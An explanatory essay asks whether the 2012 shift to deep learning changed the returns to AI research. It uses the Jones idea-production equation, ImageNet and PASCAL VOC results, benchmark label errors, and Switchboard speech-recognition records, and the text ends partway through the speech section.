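# The 2012 deep learning transition and the returns to AI research

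## What happened around 2012, and what would it mean for research returns to reset?

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs that learn a task from examples. It uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations, arranged in layers, whose settings a training procedure adjusts until the output is right. Until about 2012, most researchers in image and speech recognition instead decided for themselves which properties of a picture or sound mattered, wrote code to measure them, and fed the measurements to a fairly simple learning method. Within a few years neural networks had displaced that approach, first in speech recognition and computer vision and later in machine translation. The number of researchers working on neural networks and the money spent on them grew rapidly.

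Economists who study research find that in most fields, sustaining the same rate of improvement takes more and more people as the field matures. A new approach might undo this through a reset, in which research productivity jumps at the switch and then declines again as researchers use up the easy ideas. But the deep learning boom that began around 2012 has other possible explanations, including a surge of effort and much faster chips, and telling them apart requires a precise definition of research productivity.

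### Neural networks and the methods they replaced

The basic unit of a neural network, the neuron, takes in numbers, computes a weighted average and passes on a result. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the first layer of neurons receives the brightness of each pixel and the last gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights start out random. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how the training program then shows the network a picture of a 2, strengthens the connections that push towards the answer "2", weakens the ones that push elsewhere, and repeats this with many pictures.

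In a network with several layers, it is hard to know whether to raise or lower a weight in the middle, because changing it affects every layer after it. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, works backwards from the last layer. At each layer it uses the chain rule of calculus to estimate whether raising a given weight would bring the output closer to the right answer.

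Such a network learns what to look for, unlike a system with hand-designed features. Someone building a vision system in 2008 might have counted the edges running in each direction in each small patch of a picture, then passed the counts to a support vector machine, a method that finds the boundary best separating one group of examples from another. Only that last step involved learning. To improve the system, a researcher had to think of better measurements, which took knowledge of the task. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their breakthrough 2012 paper with a new prologue, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that most of the field assumed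 a network could never learn to classify natural images from labelled examples alone.

The ImageNet contest changed that view. Fei-Fei Li's group had collected about 14 million labelled photographs, and from 2010 Li ran a yearly competition on a smaller set covering 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won the first two rounds, with the second winner only slightly better than the first. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at Toronto, and their adviser Hinton entered a convolutional neural network, later named AlexNet. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics processors (GPUs, chips built for video games) in a bedroom at his parents' house, adjusting and retraining it over a year (Hsu 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). Each training run took five or six days.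 AlexNet won with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks then rose from almost none to almost all.

AlexNet's design was not especially new. LeCun had described a seven-layer network of the same family in 1998, with 60,000 adjustable weights. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights.

### Research productivity, and the example of computer chips

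Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever a field is trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers trying to improve it:

research productivity = growth rate of A ÷ number of researchers

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth of roughly 35 percent a year held for nearly half a century, but the research effort needed to sustain that pace rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.8 percent a year, halving roughly every ten years. Had productivity stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate.

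Two details of the method matter for repeating the exercise on AI. First, growth means percentage growth, so a field that adds the same absolute amount every year counts as slowing down. Bloom and colleagues remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been the more accurate title. Second, the result depends on whose research effort is counted. The 18-fold figure comes from dividing the main chip firms' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Productivity falls under every count, by a factor of 8 with a narrower measure of relevant spending, 26 with a broader one, and 347 with Intel alone, because Intel was tiny in 1971. Counting only deep learning researchers from 2010 onwards will inflate the fall in the same way, because there were few of them at the start.

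For AI, a natural choice of A is algorithmic efficiency. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define it as the inverse of the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) that a method needs to reach a given level of capability. In their example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, so A rose 700-fold by that measure.

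### The Jones law of motion

Research productivity describes a trend without explaining it. For an explanation economists mostly turn to an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, so a value of 0.10 means that efficiency is rising by 10 percent a year. On the right, I stands for research input, such as the number of researchers.

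The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help at any one moment. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. With λ = 1/2, doubling them multiplies it by only about 1.4, because some of them duplicate each other's work, an effect economists call stepping on toes. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder research becomes as a field advances. If β = 1/2, the same team achieves half the growth rate once A has quadrupled; if β = 0, research never gets harder. The multiplier θ (theta) covers everything else that affects how productive research in a field is.

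Now suppose A grows at a constant rate. The left side of the equation then stands still, so the right side must stand still as well. But A^(−β) shrinks every year, at β times the growth rate of A, and only growth in research input can make up for it. The term I^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of I. For the two to cancel,

λ × (growth of I) = β × (growth of A)

and therefore

r = λ/β = (growth of A) ÷ (growth of I)

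Bloom and colleagues call r the returns to research effort. In the long run, r is also the number of times A doubles each time the total research ever done in the field doubles. A field with r = 1 that increases its number of researchers by 10 percent a year improves by 10 percent a year. If it stops adding researchers, it keeps improving, but at a rate that falls towards zero.

Research productivity can fall even when returns are high, as it did in chips. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and divide the 7 percent annual fall in productivity by the 35 percent annual growth in chip density to get a β of 0.2, which implies an r of about 5. Only one of their other β estimates, one of two for cotton, shows milder diminishing returns. Productivity in chips fell fast because research effort grew fast. A steep fall in AI research productivity after 2012 would therefore not, on its own, prove that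 returns were poor.

The shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other is exact when growth is steady. When growth isn't steady, the shortcut can still work if research input rises continuously and λ is large enough, but it can mislead if λ is small, a weakness Erdil and colleagues examine. A technological transition is almost by definition a departure from steady growth, so the shortcut is least reliable for the years around 2012.

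### Four ways to double the speed of progress

An invented field shows how much a chart of progress can leave out. Suppose A has risen from 1 to 16, β and λ both equal 1/2, θ is 0.04, and there are 100 researchers. Growth is then 0.04 × 1/4 × 10, or 10 percent a year. The number of researchers also grows by 10 percent a year, so the field is in steady growth with r = 1. Suppose also that progress depends on the computing power available for experiments, which multiplies growth by its square root. Nobody has included computing power in the equation, but it has stayed at 1 for years, so the omission has made no difference.

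One year, growth doubles to 20 percent. Any of the changes in the table would do it.

| What changes | Growth rate of A | Growth per 100 researchers | Long-run growth if researchers keep rising 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 × 1/4 × 10 = 10% | 10 points | 10% |
| θ jumps from 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.08 × 1/4 × 10 = 20% | 20 points | 10% |
| β falls from 1/2 to 1/4 | 0.04 × 1/2 × 10 = 20% | 20 points | 20% |
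| I surges from 100 to 400 | 0.04 × 1/4 × 20 = 20% | 5 points | 10% |
| Experimental compute quadruples | 0.04 × 1/4 × 10 × 2 = 20% | 20 points | 10%, or 20% if compute also keeps rising 10% a year |

On a chart of A against time, all four produce the same kink in the same year with the same new slope. They diverge later, but slowly. If θ jumps, the growth rate drifts back down to about 14 percent after ten years and 12 percent after twenty, whereas if β falls, it stays at 20 percent. Three years after the change, A is 28 in one case and 29 in the other, a difference too small to detect with any computer vision benchmark.

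Counting researchers helps distinguish the surge in effort from the other three changes, because the surge halves measured research productivity while the others double it. Hidden compute is a harder problem. If it keeps growing by 10 percent a year, an analyst unaware of it will divide 20 by 10 and report that r has risen to 2, even though λ/β has not changed. This case is worth taking seriously because hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes this pattern and suggests that it may arise because faster machines let researchers try more complicated algorithms.

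Better statistics can only partly solve this problem. Erdil and colleagues calculate that fitting the equation's three unknowns requires growth rates and inputs for at least three periods, or four if the data contain even simple random noise. Few areas of AI have that many periods of data on each side of 2012. They also report that, in practice, every measure of research input may fail to fit the data significantly better than assuming that input has no effect.

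Erdil and colleagues have one good data series, and it contains a small version of the 2012 transition. It comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test and record every improvement. Stockfish's efficiency rose in small steps from 2013, then jumped in 2020 when the developers added neural networks. Erdil and colleagues account for the jump by allowing sudden changes in the random part of their model while keeping the parameters fixed. This treats a breakthrough as a lucky draw from an unchanged process. The jump could equally reflect a lasting rise in the parameter θ, and a single jump gives little basis for choosing between the two interpretations.

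### What a reset looks like in the equation

Suppose the 16 in the example represents progress made with hand-designed features, and that after a switch to a new approach, the difficulty of the next step depends only on progress since the switch. The count goes back from 16 to 1, the term A^(−β) rises from 1/4 to 1, and growth rises from 10 percent to 40 percent. Algebraically, this is the same as multiplying θ by four. β and r have not changed, so returns diminish as they did before, from the new starting point.

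A change in the returns themselves, by contrast, requires a lower β or a higher λ, and is followed by a slower decline. The immediate jump in the table's third row depends on the units. If the analyst had set A to 1 in the year of the switch, a lower β would have changed nothing at first and would have shown only in later years. The size of the leap around 2012 is therefore very weak evidence about whether r rose, and what researchers got for their effort in the years afterwards is much better evidence.

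Research productivity has sometimes risen in fields outside computing. Bloom and colleagues found that it rose substantially in two categories of cancer research between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then declined. They suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) looks for this pattern in computer science, using the abstracts of 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025. It counts a noun as an idea once it has appeared in at least ten papers in two successive years, and tracks when these nouns arrive and disappear. The share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, but decayed after each rise. The stock of ideas in use later dropped below its ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and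 severely after the Transformer.

This pattern is what a reset should look like, repeated and apparently speeding up. But the count tracks only vocabulary. It measures neither A nor research productivity, and a new noun may stand for a thousandfold saving in compute or for nothing useful. Lu and colleagues also dispute an assumption behind the Jones law, that difficulty is a property of the ideas and researchers matter only through their number. They argue that ten thousand researchers who converge on one approach do not search in ten thousand directions. In the equation, such crowding would look like a low λ or a θ that falls over time, and an analyst could easily mistake it for an exhausted pool of ideas.

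### Three explanations and what they predict

If new ideas drove the boom, the acceleration should have begun with a discovery, and the methods that won in 2012 should have been recent. Productivity per researcher should have jumped at once and then declined as researchers used up the best new ideas, even while hiring and hardware continued to grow. The paper that popularised backpropagation was 26 years old in 2012, and the basic idea was older still, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation. But an old idea can lead to new refinements, and those would be the new ideas that researchers used up. The ingredients of AlexNet and the improvements that came after it therefore need separate dating.

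The sharpest prediction of the research-input explanation is that the extra researchers and money came before the faster progress. Success attracts both, so every explanation predicts a rise in head count after 2012, and that rise supports this one only if progress sped up again afterwards. The explanation predicts little about the age of the winning ideas, because a larger workforce would both invent new methods and revive old ones. It clearly predicts no jump in productivity. Output per researcher should fall as soon as the extra researchers arrive, as in the example, and progress should slow when recruitment does.

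Krizhevsky and colleagues lean towards compute, together with data, as the explanation. They write in their prologue that the networks of the 1980s disappointed because they "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". If this is right, the winning ideas should be old ones that failed on earlier machines, and each field should switch when the computing its task requires becomes affordable. Productivity per researcher should stay high while compute keeps growing and fade when that growth stops, and most of the jump should vanish once the equation includes compute. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two ways compute can act. More compute in a training run improves the resulting model without any gain in A, while more compute for experiments helps researchers find better algorithms. A chart of benchmark error rates combines both effects.

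Computer vision didn't shift to deep learning until 2012, which is a little hard to explain by chips alone, because GPUs were already speeding up machine learning years earlier. According to *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung made a neural network run nearly twenty times faster on a GPU in 2004, and Rajat Raina and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 72.6 times for some learning algorithms in 2008. Nvidia announced CUDA, the software that opened its GPUs to general use, in 2006.

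New data may account for part of the delay. Li's group finished ImageNet in 2009, and before that, Li said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, "people did not believe in data". If a lack of data held old ideas back, we would expect much the same pattern as if a lack of compute had, with the ideas starting to work in each field soon after a large enough dataset appeared. But the delay would be measured from the arrival of the dataset, and the datasets for speech and translation developed separately from ImageNet.

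Several of these explanations could be true together. In a Jones-type equation the inputs multiply, so if better ideas double the growth rate and more compute doubles it again, progress is four times as fast, and each input accounts for half of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Credit can't be divided this way when the inputs are useless without each other. Hsu describes neural networks, large datasets and GPUs as each needing the others. In that case, the whole gain can be credited to either ImageNet or GPUs, depending on which is assumed to have been available already. Compute and ideas can be just as hard to separate, because a faster chip may make it worth refining an idea that everyone had known and dismissed for twenty years, which creates the pool of easy improvements that the first explanation requires.

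## Did image recognition improve faster after 2012?

The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by about 9 percent between 2010 and 2011, by 36 percent in 2012, when AlexNet won, and by an average of 40 percent a year over the next three years. By that measure, progress in image recognition sped up a great deal, and the faster pace continued after AlexNet. The earlier rate is weak evidence, though, because the contest had run only twice before AlexNet won it. An older contest, PASCAL VOC, gives a longer record of hand-designed methods, and compared with that record, the gain from switching to neural networks equaled two or three years of earlier progress.

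All of these figures combine better methods with bigger training runs, so none of them measures algorithmic efficiency.

### The winning entries from 2010 to 2017

The contest ranked programs by top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the labelled category was not among the five the program named. The table's results up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by the contest's organisers (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The later results, up to 2017, come from ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview*.

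| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error | Fall from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | Hand-designed image signatures, support vector machines | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Eight-layer convolutional network | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Average of several large convolutional networks | 11.7% | 29% |
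| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deeper and wider convolutional network | 6.66% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Combination of residual networks up to 152 layers deep | 3.57% | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Combination of existing convolutional networks | 3.0% | 16% |
| 2017 | WMW | Convolutional network that learns how to weight its own features | 2.25% | 25% |

AlexNet's better-known error rate of 15.3 percent comes from a version that was also trained on extra ImageNet photographs. The version trained only on the contest's own data had an error rate of 16.4 percent, which is fairer to compare with the runner-up's 26.2 percent.

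The organisers kept the same categories and photographs from 2012 onwards, so each laboratory's results can be compared across years. The Oxford team's error rate fell from 27.0 percent in 2012, when it used hand-designed features, to 15.2 percent in 2013 and then to 7.3 percent in 2014, when it used networks of up to 19 layers. Amsterdam's fell from 29.6 to 14.3 percent in one year. Most of the 2013 entrants used convolutional networks, and nine teams beat AlexNet's 16.4 percent. The 2013 results show that other laboratories could reproduce the 2012 result and improve on it within a year.

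### How many years of progress was AlexNet worth?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's improvement would have taken 3 years on the earlier trend if measured by the raw error rate, 4 by its logarithm and 6 by its reciprocal. The group prefers the logarithm and the reciprocal, because cutting error from 50 to 49 percent is surely easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent.

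The number of extra years of progress made in 2012 is the change in the winning score from 2011 to 2012 divided by the change from 2010 to 2011, minus one for the year of progress expected anyway. The reciprocal of the error rate is the average number of photographs a program classifies per mistake.

| Scale | Change 2010–11 | Change 2011–12 | Ratio | Ratio minus one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 years |
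| Logarithm (base 2) of error | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 years |
| Photographs per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 years |

Any comparison with the trend before 2012 depends on the 2.4 points gained between 2010 and 2011. Two scores are enough to calculate a slope, but not to tell whether the trend was straight or curved, or how much it varied from year to year. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous" for this reason. The two scores also come from different tests, since the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, removing some, such as "New Zealand beach", that had no clear object to locate. Only 11 teams entered in 2010, and four in 2011.

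Small changes to the record therefore change the answer a lot. If NEC had not entered in 2010, the best error rate that year would have been Xerox's 33.6 percent, and the earlier trend would have been 7.8 points a year. AlexNet's jump would then shrink to 0.2 years measured by raw error and 1.5 years measured by its reciprocal.

The jump was arguably bigger. The best entry without a neural network in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. If we count it as a third point on the old trend, hand-designed methods had improved by only 1 percentage point a year since 2010, and AlexNet was about 10 years ahead of them measured by raw error, 13 by the logarithm of error and 17 by its reciprocal. But the organisers had just replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which may have made the 2012 test harder and hidden some of the older methods' progress.

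The estimates range from a few months to 17 years, which is too wide to support any claim about the size of the discontinuity. AI Impacts concluded from the trend it chose that AlexNet was not a jump of more than ten years, but another reasonable trend implies that it was.

### The pace before and after

The years after AlexNet are a better guide than the jump itself, because they contain more results and a fixed test.

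| Scale | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–15, per year | 2015–17, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of error removed | 2.4 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Proportional fall in error | 9% | 36% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra photographs per mistake | 0.3 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 8.2 |

Progress was faster from 2012 to 2015 than from 2010 to 2011 on all three scales, but the size of the speed-up ranged from 1.8 times in raw error to 22 times in the reciprocal. Replacing NEC's 2010 score with Xerox's would turn the speed-up in raw error into a slowdown, though progress after 2012 would still be clearly faster on the other two scales. Xerox's error fell by 23 percent between 2010 and 2011, well short of the 40 percent a year from 2012 to 2015.

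Most other statements about the shape of the curve depend on the scale. Raw error fell exceptionally fast in 2012 and more slowly straight afterwards. In proportional terms, error fell more in both 2014 and 2015 than in 2012, so AlexNet looks like the start of a fast period rather than its peak. After 2015, progress slowed sharply in raw error and by about half in proportional terms, but did not slow in photographs per mistake. Whether the chart suggests a burst of easy ideas that then ran out therefore also depends on the scale.

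The proportional scale has the strongest justification. In deep learning, error often falls as a power of the data and compute used. When it does, steady percentage growth in those inputs produces a steady percentage fall in error. The proportional scale also matches the Jones equation, which uses percentage growth.

The contest's second task, in which a program must also mark where the object is, used the same categories and photographs, but by far its biggest improvement came in 2015, three years later than in the first task. The winning error fell from 43 percent in 2011 to 34 percent with AlexNet in 2012, then to 30 percent in 2013, 25 percent in 2014 and 9 percent in 2015.

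Comparing programs with people is a way to measure progress without choosing a scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020) finds that programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, which AlexNet did in 2012, and then three years to pass a trained one. The untrained level is the median error of five people, about 19 percent. The trained level is the 5.1 percent error of a single annotator who first practised on 500 photographs. A second annotator, who practised on 100, had an error of 12.0 percent. The three-year figure is well documented, but the 14-year figure does not establish how slow progress was before 2012, because it starts from a 1998 network that read handwriting and nobody ran the systems of the intervening years on ImageNet.

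### The longer record of PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC was the leading contest in object recognition before ImageNet. Competing programs had to find 20 kinds of object, such as cars, cats and sofas. In the detection task, a program drew a box around each object, and the box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half the total area the two boxes covered. The score, mean average precision, is high when a program finds most of the objects with few false alarms, and a perfect program would score 100 percent.

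Lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh, based on the contest's results pages, list the top detection scores from 2007 to 2012 as 17, 23, 28, 37, 41 and 41 percent. The top score rose by nearly 7 points a year up to 2010 and by 2 points a year afterwards. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) that performance had plateaued, with small gains coming from combining systems and from minor variants of successful methods.

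The organisers' retrospective, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, is less pessimistic. The organisers had added new photographs to the old ones each year since 2009, so they could score every entry from 2009 to 2012 on the 2009 test photographs. They found that the best detection score rose gradually for most kinds of object, though the trend was weaker than in classification, where a program only has to say whether an object is present.

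The plateau was probably due in part to a lack of new training data. The organisers enlarged the training set from 4,332 photographs in 2008 to 11,540 in 2011, and the photographs they labelled probably account for some of the steady progress before 2011. They added none for detection in 2012, the year the top score stopped rising. Hand-designed systems did benefit from more data. When Amsterdam's team retrained its 2013 system on a larger ImageNet detection set, with no other changes, its score rose from 22.6 to 26.3 percent.

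Hand-designed methods were still improving on some tasks in 2012. That year's classification winner, from Singapore, used hand-designed features and a support vector machine, and beat the best 2011 results for 19 of the 20 kinds of object without any new training photographs. In segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or the background, the winning score rose by 4 points, although the training set had also grown by over 30 percent. Everingham and colleagues found that a simple combination of the 2012 classification entries beat the best single entry by 3.6 points on average. The older approach still had some room for improvement when neural networks displaced it, so it is hard to argue that researchers switched because they had nothing left to try.

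Girshick and colleagues brought neural networks to this contest with R-CNN. The system uses an existing method to pick out about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object, then stretches or squeezes each region to a fixed size. A network of AlexNet's design turns each region into 4,096 numbers, which a support vector machine for each kind of object uses to score the region. R-CNN reached 53.3 percent on the 2012 test, 12.4 points above the contest winner's average of 40.9 percent, a relative gain of 30 percent.

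The most informative comparison is between R-CNN and an older Amsterdam system, because both start from the same candidate regions. On the 2010 test, Amsterdam's hand-designed features scored 35.1 percent and R-CNN's learned features scored 50.2 percent. A final step that adjusts the boxes raised R-CNN's score to 53.7 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing the features, which researchers had been designing by hand for a decade.

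PASCAL scores rose by an average of about 5 points a year from 2007 to 2012. At that rate, R-CNN's 12.4-point gain equals about two and a half years of progress, and it came roughly a year after the last contest. This estimate is more reliable than any based on the early ImageNet scores, though PASCAL's organisers used entirely new photographs each year until 2009 and changed the scoring formula in 2010. The gain reflects both R-CNN's method and its additional training data. Its network trained on the ImageNet contest's 1.2 million labelled photographs, about a hundred times as many as the PASCAL set contained, before it trained on any from PASCAL.

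Detection, like ImageNet classification, kept improving after its first large gain. Replacing the AlexNet-style network in R-CNN with Oxford's 16-layer one raised its score on PASCAL's 2007 test from 58.5 to 66.0 percent. In ImageNet's own detection contest, which began in 2013, the winning score rose from 22.6 to 43.9 percent in a year. Russakovsky and colleagues tested how much of that rise came from extra training data and found that each addition was worth only about 1 to 4 points. The best score reached 62.1 percent in 2015 and 73.2 percent in 2017, according to ImageNet's results pages. Detection scores therefore rose faster in the years after the switch than in even the good years of the hand-designed era, though ImageNet's test, with 200 categories, differs from PASCAL's, with 20.

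### Label errors, saturation and ImageNet today

The gains in image recognition after 2012 were real, though ImageNet scores overstated absolute accuracy. Researchers had competed on the same photographs for a decade, so their models might have become good at ImageNet and little else. To check, Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure and built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Every model did worse on the new photographs, but the ranking of the models barely changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one on the new. Later models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had merely been tuning them to the old test.

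Wrong labels are a more serious problem, particularly for the last years of the contest. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs and found five errors, or 0.3 percent. Later checks of the validation set, a companion set of 50,000 photographs with public labels, found far more. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first put the share at 6 percent, after people reviewed photographs that an algorithm had flagged, and then raised it to nearly 20 percent after experts examined a sample of the rest. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough relabelling so far, found about 12 percent of the labels wrong. It also found that a third of the photographs show objects from more than one category, and that 3.8 percent show none of the 1,000 categories. The gap between 0.3 and 12 percent probably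 reflects stricter checking, especially of similar-looking species, which the organisers named as the main remaining source of error.

Top-5 error hides much of this, because a program can name several objects in the picture among its five guesses and still include the official answer. However, some errors must remain that no program could avoid without cheating, and they distort the end of the series most. Suppose, for illustration, that they make up 1 percentage point. The avoidable error then fell by 9 percent from 2010 to 2011, by 45 percent a year from 2012 to 2015, and by 30 percent a year from 2015 to 2017. The corresponding figures for total error are 9, 40 and 21 percent. The acceleration around 2012 hardly changes, but part of the slowdown after 2015 is an artefact of the test.

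After the contest's last classification round, in 2017, researchers mostly reported top-1 accuracy, which allows a single guess. By 2020 this measure of progress was becoming less reliable. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) tested models on a new, more carefully made set of labels and found that recent models' predictions matched the new labels more closely than the original ImageNet labels did. Gains on the original labels still tended to come with gains on the new ones, but the link was weaker than before.

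Google's CoCa model reached 91.0 percent top-1 accuracy in 2022. If 12 percent of the labels are wrong, a program that always gave the right answer would score at most 88 percent, so a model that scores 91 percent must match some of the wrong labels. Models can learn these mistakes from the training photographs, which people labelled by the same procedure. The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues fits that explanation. Correcting the labels raises the accuracy of models trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 percent, but it raises the accuracy of general-purpose models that handle both images and text by 5 to 6 percent. Top-1 accuracy remains the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, but it no longer separates better models from worse ones at the top of the range.

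Harder versions of the test also contain mislabeled photographs. ImageNet-Hard collects photographs that earlier models got wrong, and a model can be marked wrong because the label is incorrect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36 percent of the photographs in ImageNet-Hard are mislabeled, or 44 percent after allowing for errors that the automated judges missed.

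## Did speech recognition improve faster once neural networks took over?

Speech recognition switched to neural networks about a year before computer vision did, and it has a longer benchmark record. On recorded telephone conversations, the field's standard test, the error rate fell by about 15 percent a year in the late 1990s but did not improve between 2004 and 2011. After neural networks arrived, it fell by 11 to 17 percent a year until 2017, depending on the test. Neural networks ended the plateau, but they probably did not make progress faster than it had been in the late 1990s.

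### How the older systems worked

To calculate a word error rate, researchers compare a program's transcript with one that a person made. They count the words the program got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words in the person's transcript. If someone says "I think it was in May" and the program writes "I think it is May", it has made two errors in six words, a rate of 33 percent.

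Switchboard, the best-known test, is a collection of telephone calls from the 1990s in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. Callers hesitate, repeat themselves and restart sentences, which makes their speech hard to transcribe. Most later results were measured on two hours of Switchboard calls, with 40 speakers, from an evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in 2000.

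The older systems combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures. They cut the audio into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and reduced each slice to a dozen or so numbers with a hand-designed formula. The hidden Markov model described a word as a series of speech sounds and each sound as three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end, with probabilities for staying in a state or moving on. Because neighbouring sounds change how a sound is pronounced, systems modelled each sound separately for each pair of neighbours, then merged similar states until several thousand remained. For each state, a Gaussian mixture (a sum of several dozen bell curves) gave the probability of the numbers in a slice. A language model gave the probability of each word given the words before it, and a search procedure picked the sentence with the highest combined probability. At first, deep learning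 replaced only the Gaussian mixtures.

### Fast progress until 2004, then a plateau

The Switchboard error rate fell from 43 percent in 1995 to 19.3 percent for Cambridge University's system in 2000 and 15.2 percent for IBM's in 2004, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015). NIST's evaluations also show rapid gains in the 1990s. In autumn 1997 the best of six systems had an error rate of 35.1 percent on a newer set of Switchboard calls, according to ISIP, a speech research group. On broadcast news, which is easier to transcribe, the lowest error rate fell from 16.2 to 13.5 percent in the year to 1998 (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, 1998).

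Speech recognition improved quickly during part of the early 2000s. From 2002 to 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA funded a speech programme called EARS. Under that programme, IBM brought the error rate on NIST's 2003 test down to 16.1 percent in 2004, from 20.4 percent for the best system a year earlier (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006, *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*). A rival team from BBN and LIMSI cut its error rate by 22.8 percent over the same year (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005, *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English conversational telephone speech recognition system*). Much of this improvement probably came from additional training data. IBM had ten times as much transcribed speech as before, and its main new training technique reduced the error rate by only 6.7 percent.

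The record contains little after 2004. The programme had ended, and researchers left its test sets unused for more than a decade, according to *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Some of the plateau may therefore reflect less funding and less measurement, so it is weak evidence that researchers had run out of ways to improve the older approach.

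### Two methods, one set of recordings

Deep networks first did well in 2009 on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. At about the same time, Tara Sainath and colleagues made a similar gain on TIMIT with conventional techniques borrowed from larger systems, so the 2009 result did not show that the older method was obsolete. The first success with a large vocabulary came when George Dahl and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on 24 hours of spoken queries to Microsoft's Bing. It got 30.4 percent of sentences wrong, compared with 36.2 percent for a strong Gaussian-mixture system.

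Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same method to Switchboard. They trained both kinds of system on the same 309 hours of calls and used the same language model. The error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent on part of NIST's 2003 test and from 23.6 to 16.1 percent on the 2000 test.

Extra speech lowers the error rate by itself, as it had at IBM in 2004, so without equal training data nobody could have told how much of the gain came from the network. The improvement can also be measured in hours of speech. A Gaussian-mixture system needed about 2,000 hours of calls, adjustments for each speaker and several passes over the recording to reach a 17.1 percent error rate on the 2000 test.

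The comparison did not control for training compute or the quality of the older system, however. The network had 45 million weights against 29 million parameters in the Gaussian mixtures, and the 309-hour baseline made a single pass with no adjustment for the speaker. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint paper by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, compares the two kinds of system on several tasks with equal training data.

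| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2003 test | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Switchboard, 2000 test | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

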